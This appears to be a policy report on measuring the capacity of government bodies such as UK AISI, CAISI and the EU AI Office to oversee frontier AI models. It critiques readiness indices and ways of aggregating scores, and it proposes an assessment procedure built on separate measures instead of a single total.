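The United Kingdom scores higher than the United States on all three pillars that touch on oversight (Policy Capacity, Governance and Resilience). The United States comes first overall largely because of its computing infrastructure and its AI industry, which together account for half the index's weight. If the index used only the three oversight pillars and kept their relative weights, the United Kingdom would score 92, France 86 and the United States 84.

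Even that version would be a poor measure of oversight. Australia, Egypt and Serbia also score 100 for Policy Capacity, so a perfect score can't show that a country has anything like UK AISI. The definitions of the six pillars mention neither staff who can test models nor penalties for companies that break the rules. In their chapter on sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues note that Kenya is the region's only member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and that only four countries there have a national strategy with a detailed method for assessing risks. If the index gives points for these things, they are probably its closest measure of the ability to test models, though a government can join the network without having anyone who can do so.

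The ranks are also less precise than they look. Only about three points separate the Netherlands in 4th place from Spain in 13th. If all six pillars had equal weight, Denmark would rise from 11th to 5th and China would fall from 8th to 12th.

Data errors have moved countries about as far. Oxford Insights published this edition with incorrect scores in December 2025, then replaced it in January. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) used the first version and reported that the Philippines had climbed seven places to 49th. The correction moved the Philippines up another six places, to 43rd, and China down from 6th to 8th.

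Comparisons with earlier years are riskier still. China ranked 23rd in the 2024 edition, but that edition used three equally weighted pillars and measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. Some of China's rise to 8th may come from the new method. Iida and colleagues think even 8th place understates China's position, because outsiders can see so little of what its government does.

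### The questions other indices ask

*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) lists the indicators behind several of these rankings. Its table compares the IMF's and Stanford's indicators with those of the Global Index on Responsible AI, produced by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank.

| Index | What it is meant to show | Closest to oversight | Technical staff, model testing or enforcement |
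|---|---|---|---|
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | Whether an economy is ready to adopt AI | Government effectiveness, and how well the law adapts to digital business | None |
| Stanford Global AI Vibrancy Tool | How active a country's AI sector is | AI laws passed, and mentions of AI in legislatures | None |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Whether a government protects human rights as AI spreads | Evidence that the government carries out its AI policies | Some evidence of enforcement, but no known count of testers or tests |

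The headings in the IMF's index do not fully show what it measures. One heading is "strong legal frameworks and enforcement mechanisms", but no indicator under it counts investigations or fines. The indicators are general measures of government and business law, some drawn from opinion surveys. Elsewhere, the index includes the number of fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post, which are relevant to whether a country's shops can sell online but have no bearing on whether its government can test a model.

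The "responsible AI" category in Stanford's tool only counts papers submitted to academic conferences. A country could score well in it because its universities study AI safety, even if its government employed no testers. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) has a similar weakness, because its research pillar counts publications and patents about AI safety. Stanford lets users change the weights, but this can't account for anything the index doesn't record.

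The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest to measuring oversight because it checks whether rules are implemented as well as whether they exist. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* explains that, for the second edition, local experts in 135 countries looked for evidence of implementation, such as institutions, monitoring systems and budgets. They found it in only 55% of the cases where a framework was in force. An index that counted only laws and strategies would have rated the other 45% just as highly.

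However, the index covers topics from children's rights to AI's water use, and evidence that a government is carrying out a policy doesn't show that it does so well. The Center also argues that governments already treat AI safety too much as a technical problem and neglect the harm to people. A country that built an excellent model-testing institute and did little else would rightly do badly on this index.

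GAO's framework lists more than 200 indicators from seven sources, including the indices from the IMF, Stanford and Oxford Insights (2024 edition). None of these indicators counts an oversight body's technical staff, the models it has tested or the penalties it has imposed. The closest ones measure whether the government has a body dedicated to AI and whether it develops AI skills in the public sector.

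### How an average hides a missing function

A country that scored 90 for infrastructure, 85 for skills, 95 for strategy and 10 for oversight would have an arithmetic mean of (90 + 85 + 95 + 10) ÷ 4 = 70, a fairly high score despite its very weak oversight.

A geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which gives about 52. A third rule uses only the lowest score, 10. The table shows how each total changes when the oversight or skills score rises by ten points.

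| Rule | Total | If oversight rises from 10 to 20 | If skills rise from 85 to 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Geometric mean | 51.9 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Minimum | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The arithmetic mean lets strengths fully offset weaknesses. Ten points count the same wherever a country gains them, so a country could offset having no oversight by improving its broadband.

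A geometric mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses only in part, and less so as the weakness gets worse. Doubling any one score has the same effect on the total, so the easiest way to raise the total is usually to improve the weakest area. The method fails when any score is zero, because the total is then zero too. In Oxford Insights' index, 18 countries, including Bolivia, score zero for Policy Capacity. A geometric mean would put them all in joint last place, although Bolivia currently ranks 139th and South Sudan 194th.

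If the total is the minimum score, strengths can't make up for a weakness at all. That is realistic when a task needs every part to work, as a model evaluation does. But the total then depends only on the lowest score, so a country with 10 in all four areas would get the same total as the one in the example, and any error in measuring the weakest area would pass straight into the total.

The right rule for combining measures depends on whether the things measured can replace each other. Averaging a regulator's money and staff makes some sense, because money can partly replace staff by paying for contractors. Averaging makes less sense for legal access to a model and the ability to test it, because access can't replace that ability.

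The arithmetic mean of 70 is generous to the index because it includes a score for oversight. If the index leaves oversight out, the same country scores (90 + 85 + 95) ÷ 3 = 90. Most readiness indices are closer to leaving oversight out, and switching to a geometric mean would not fix them.

A low score in one area can have little effect on a country's total in real indices too. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th in the Oxford Insights index despite scoring only 43 for Resilience, the pillar that includes monitoring risks to national security. Resilience carries a tenth of the weight, so raising that score to the United Kingdom's 83 would add four points to the Emirates' total.

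### Comparing the ranks with the oversight bodies

Readiness ranks do not appear to reflect oversight capacity. Oxford Insights ranks the United States first and the United Kingdom third, although the UK has the stronger oversight body. UK AISI has roughly three times as many technical staff as its US counterpart, CAISI, seems to have in total, and it publishes far more model tests.

The EU is harder to place because the index ranks its member states separately. France is 2nd, Slovakia is 73rd, and the median member state, Lithuania, is 29th. The same AI Office enforces the rules on frontier models for all of them, including the rules for OpenAI, so their different ranks reflect differences in computing, industry and national policy rather than in frontier model oversight.

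The Global Index on Responsible AI ranks the countries differently. The United Kingdom is 7th and EU members take 11 of the top 15 places, while the United States is outside the top 15 with 53.34 points. Kyrgyzstan, which Oxford Insights ranks 119th, scores less than two points below the United States. The high European scores may partly reflect the AI Act's binding rules. But the researchers' evidence ends on 30 September 2025, ten months before the AI Office could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so the scores can't reflect how well the office has enforced them.

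This index ranks the United Kingdom above the United States, as a comparison of UK AISI and CAISI would. That is very weak evidence that the index measures oversight, because a random ranking would put two countries in the right order half the time. Three cases are also too few to establish a correlation. A random ranking would put all three in the right order one time in six, and the third case here has no single rank. The comparison can only show that a country can have a high readiness rank and a small oversight body, as the United States does.

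An index of "AI governance" may not measure oversight any better than a readiness index does. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* describes a Chinese index that ranks the United States first and China second among 40 countries. The Global Index on Responsible AI ranks China fifth in Asia, behind Kyrgyzstan. Both rankings could be accurate under their own definitions of governance.

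### What readiness indices are good for

The IMF wanted to know which economies could adopt AI, and Stanford wanted to compare AI industries. None of the publishers set out to measure oversight of frontier developers. For most of the 195 countries in Oxford Insights' index, the pressing questions are whether people have reliable internet access and whether the government has usable data. Very few of them have a frontier developer to oversee. Anyone who cites a country's rank as proof that its regulator is competent is misusing the index.

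This defence is a little weaker for the latest Oxford Insights index than for earlier ones. Iida and colleagues broadened the index partly because they thought governments should also be judged on how they limit AI's harms. Since the index now treats this as part of readiness, they could reasonably add an indicator for whether anyone in government can check a developer's claims.

The indices are still useful for other purposes. A development bank could use the pillar scores to decide whether a country needs data centres or data protection law first. A minister could look up which neighbouring countries have already solved a problem. The indices can also show broad gaps between what governments promise and what they do. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), which discusses another index from Chinese research institutions,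 reports that many middle-income countries have AI policies but struggle to enforce them. For all these uses, the separate scores are more informative than the total.

The indices can also provide some background for assessing an oversight body. The United States scored 88 for Development and Diffusion, which suggests that CAISI has a large pool of engineers to recruit from. Any staff shortage there is therefore probably due more to pay, funding or politics than to a lack of engineers.

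### What an oversight index would need

An index of frontier AI oversight would directly compare only the few oversight bodies that test or regulate frontier models. The table lists eight indicators the index would need and the public data available for UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office in early December 2026.

| Indicator | Public data |
|---|---|
| Legal powers to demand information, gain access and impose fines | Yes, in laws and official mandates |
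| Technical staff who test models | Partial, with different definitions and no headcount for CAISI |
| Annual budget for oversight | Partial, and clear only for CAISI |
| Access to models before release | Partial, since the bodies announce some agreements but few of their terms |
| Share of major models tested | Partial, because some tests remain secret |
| Findings that led a developer to change something | Partial, mostly from the developers themselves |
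| Formal requests, orders and fines | Partial, since the AI Office has published no list of its requests |
| Staff performance in practical exercises | None |

Only the first indicator has good data for all three bodies, and it measures competence least well. An index built from the data available today would therefore give high scores for strong laws and have the same main weakness as the readiness indices.

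Broader data on AI incidents and governance don't measure regulators' technical capacity. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Those figures could help an oversight body decide where to look, but they don't show which incidents it detected. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* found that 30 of 36 countries have at least one institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector. That figure concerns governments' own use of AI, so it isn't a count of AI regulators.

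Filling in CAISI's missing technical staff count with an average, as analysts often do for gaps in an index, would probably overstate it. UK AISI has about 100 technical staff and the AI Office's safety unit has at least 21, which gives an average of about 60, but CAISI's budget seems to pay for only about 33 people in total. With only three bodies to compare, an analyst should leave the figure blank and ask CAISI for it.

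## Combining the measures into one assessment

A total score can hide that a body lacks a function entirely, so an assessor should look at the measures side by side instead of adding them up. The assessor still has to judge which weakness limits each body most.

### A procedure in five steps

1. State the task and the date. A body's task can grow while its staff stay the same. On 2 December 2026 an EU ban on AI systems that create non-consensual sexual images took effect, and the AI Office shares the job of enforcing it with national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). An assessment of the office from November is therefore already slightly out of date.

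2. Collect at least one input measure, one outside judgement and one output measure. They should come from different people. A body that supplies its own headcount, self-rating and list of achievements is marking its own work.

3. Record a date and a level of confidence for each. Confidence is high if anyone can check the claim against a law, an official record or a published test. It is medium if the claim comes from the body or its government, or if two separate reports agree. It is low for a single news report or an estimate. Two articles that relay the same original story count as one report.

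4. Look for the limiting factor. For each measure, ask what the body could do if it had twice as much of that and nothing else changed. If the answer is "about the same as now", something else is the limit.

5. Report a profile, meaning the separate measures and a few sentences on what limits the body, with no total.

### A profile of the three bodies

The table applies this to a task all three bodies share in some form: finding out whether a new frontier model is dangerous and getting someone to act on the answer.

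| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | At least 21 in the safety unit (mid-2026, medium) | About 100 (June 2026, medium) | No count; money for about 33 staff of all kinds (fiscal 2026, low) |
| Money | No usable annual figure | About £63 million a year (2026, medium) | $10 million appropriation (fiscal 2026, high) |
| Access to models | Can demand full access, with no public sign that it has (December 2026, medium) | By agreement; testing the latest models (October 2026, medium) | By agreement; seems to have tested Mythos (July 2026, low) |
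| Legal powers | Information, evaluations, orders and fines (since August 2026, high) | None (December 2026, high) | None (December 2026, high) |
| Work produced | Information requests, but no known evaluation, order or fine (December 2026, medium) | Five published evaluations of six models (February to October 2026, high) | Published tests of Chinese models, few of them since June (2026, high) |
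| Influence on decisions | Companies answered its first questions; no known change to a model (November 2026, medium) | Advises the Prime Minister; developers list faults it found (November 2026, medium) | Peripheral in two major decisions (July 2026, medium) |

The outside judgements are the weakest part of the evidence. For the AI Office, the best one available is probably Pour Demain's finding that the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate, but Pour Demain reached it before the office had its powers. For UK AISI, the best is the developers' own model cards. Members of Parliament have had less chance than developers to judge the institute. On 7 September the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. The delay isn't evidence about the quality of the institute's tests, but the committee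 can't assess the testers until it meets them. For CAISI, an assessor has to rely mostly on journalists who cite unnamed sources.

### Whether something different limits each body

The table is only partly right in suggesting that the AI Office lacks people, UK AISI lacks legal powers, and CAISI lacks money and influence.

The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three but probably far fewer technical staff than UK AISI, so a staff shortage could plausibly limit its work. It can get some outside help. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the office followed its scientific panel's advice when it sent questions to Anthropic and OpenAI, though advising on a question takes much less time than testing a model. Mätzler reports that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring in evidence that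 its own staff would struggle to find.

However, hiring more people would not settle whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act generally excludes testing before a model's release but not testing in real-world conditions, so a court may have to decide how to classify the summer's incidents.

An assessor could distinguish between these explanations by asking which cases the office has considered since August and why it dropped each one. If the usual reason is that nobody was free to work on the case, then a staff shortage is limiting the office's work. Without those answers, a staff shortage is the most likely reason for the lack of model evaluations, but a much less certain reason for the lack of orders and fines.

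UK AISI's lack of legal powers clearly limits its ability to get somebody to act, which is the second half of the task. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd answered for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A year later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control, but UK AISI had no power to enforce that.

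Legal powers would help less with the first half of the task, finding out whether a model is dangerous. Narayan's announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), says the institute was testing the latest models after work with developers "and the US Government". Its access may therefore depend partly on Washington, and a British law can't change that. Developers might also show less to an institute that could fine them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. A separate regulator, which the Commons committee on AI proposed in November, would reduce that problem. The missing powers are therefore a weakness of the British system, but the institute itself might be better off without them.

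UK AISI has considerable influence within the UK government. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from its directors when he appeared before a parliamentary committee. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The same day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

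The letter can't explain everything he did. It seems to date from 29 November, and *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) shows that he had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before. But he had also been talking to the institute in the preceding days, so its advice may have reached him before the letter did. His influence on the companies is a separate matter, since he asked them to be transparent but did not require it.

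CAISI is limited separately by its funding and its influence. More money would let it test more models, but officials would be no more obliged to consider the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million a year, CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

### Skill without influence at CAISI

Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend). Few governments employ anyone with that background. Yet when the administration made two major decisions about frontier models in 2026, CAISI was only peripherally involved in either, Transformer reports.

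The first decision was to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally made it. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and former AI adviser David Sacks.

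Politico's reporting, which Transformer summarises, supports this account. Politico named seven officials who took part in discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none of them worked at CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. When the question became whether to reopen access to the models, it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic.

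The second decision was to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approve it. Transformer gives fewer details about CAISI's part in this decision, so the Mythos case is the stronger evidence. A lack of money does not easily explain the outcome in the Mythos case. CAISI seems to have had the model, people who could test it and some results in time, but the results had little effect.

CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that it did so after realising he had worked there. Fall, an Energy Department official during Trump's first term, replaced him that month and resigned about three months later. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director and was still doing both jobs in November. Three months is very little time for a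 director to win the trust of the officials who make the decisions, and Raman has to divide his time between CAISI and NIST.

In the autumn, CAISI's reporting lines changed too. On 12 October, CNA relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published on 8 November, two former government officials said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both articles may describe the same change, so it is safest to count it only once.

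The administration's reason fits the Mythos case well, because most of the people who mattered were in the White House and CAISI's testers were not. The Associated Press also mentions a view that working more closely with the White House could raise CAISI's prominence and perhaps its funding.

Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. CAISI has reportedly halted publishing, which strengthens the critics' concern because outsiders can't tell whether anyone has softened a report they never see. Leaving CAISI entirely under the Commerce Department wouldn't guarantee its independence either, because the department's main mission is economic growth, which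 can conflict with safety. The House bill that would put CAISI into law also calls for a study of moving it out of NIST.

Being closer to the White House may not give CAISI more influence. According to The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, which would be around April. If they accepted, CAISI still had little part in the decision on GPT-5.6.

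An assessor could test both views by comparing three documents for each major decision over the next year: CAISI's original finding, the version that reached the decision-makers and the decision itself. If the decision-makers rely on the findings and the two versions match, the new arrangement is working as the administration says it should. If the versions differ without a technical reason, the critics are right. If the decision-makers ignore the findings, the change has made little difference.

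### When the measures disagree

Conflicting measures are useful because they show an assessor where to look next.

| Conflict | Possible explanations | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Few staff, strong published work | The staff are very good, or a partner did most of the work | Hours that each organisation spent on one report |
| High self-rating, no documented cases | The body is overconfident, or the task never arose | An unannounced exercise based on an invented incident |
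| Strong powers, no orders or fines | Too few staff, doubts about the law, or political caution | The recorded reason for dropping each case |
| Good tests, no effect on decisions | The results came too late, or decision-makers ignored them | Dates of the results and decisions, and a list of who received the results |
| More money, no more published tests | Slow hiring, harder tests, or secrecy | Filled posts, and a count of unpublished tests by a reviewer with security clearance |

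CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 is an example of the first conflict. The work was prompt and useful, although CAISI probably had only a few dozen staff. Suppose the assessment took 100 person-days and UK AISI's staff did 80 of them (invented figures). It would be good evidence of UK AISI's ability, but would show only that CAISI could contribute to a test. If CAISI's staff had done the 80 days instead, the assessment would suggest that CAISI can do more than its small headcount implies. Averaging a low mark for staff with a high mark for output would give CAISI a middling score, which would be wrong in both cases. Until the assessor knows how the two institutes divided the hours, the profile should keep both measures and record low confidence in what the joint assessment shows about CAISI alone.

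If a body rates itself highly but has no documented cases, the assessor can use an exercise to test the rating. If the body does well, the assessor can record that it is ready in exercises but untested in practice. If it refuses to take part, the entry should be "claimed, not shown".

Sources sometimes seem to disagree only because they count different things. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times, probably because only Transformer counts CAISI's loan.

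### A checklist for published claims

Most misleading claims about the capacity gap contain accurate numbers, and a reader can often spot the problem without knowing the right figure.

1. Mixed dates. Look for a date beside each number, because a July headcount and a December budget don't describe the same body. If the only date is the article's own, the figures may be months older.

2. Whole-agency headcounts. Check which team does the work in question. The AI Office's 145 staff include four teams outside its compliance and safety units. The opposite mistake also happens. Stan's headline said that enforcement would start with a 36-person team, but the article's summary gave 36 as the size of the evaluation unit, which leaves out the compliance staff.

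3. Undefined technical staff. Look for a description of what these people do all week. Words such as "experts" and "specialists" can include lawyers and policy advisers.

4. Announced posts counted as filled. Watch for "will", "plans" and "up to", and ask how many people have started work. The same applies to money. On 24 October the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which doesn't give the number of years. If the institute received it all in one year, its budget would nearly triple. Spread over four years, it would add about half. The £500 million in the same Budget for AI testing and cyber defence also has to help protect schools, hospitals and councils, so it is even less useful as a figure for the institute.

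5. Capital spending presented as research spending. If a claim says that companies "invest" hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, most of the money is probably for data centres and equipment. The companies' accounts usually list research and development separately, though even that figure includes far more than safety testing.

6. Questions presented as findings. Look for the legal step that the regulator has taken. Punto Informatico's headline says that the Commission has opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI, but the article describes requests for information. Hardwareluxx, writing about the same requests, points out that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

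This invented claim contains several of these mistakes: "Europe's 145 AI inspectors, now joined by 38 more, face four companies that spend $725 billion a year on AI research." A more accurate version is: "At the end of July 2026, the AI Office had 72 people in its compliance and safety units, and the Commission had asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Four technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on buildings and equipment. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on testing their models for safety."
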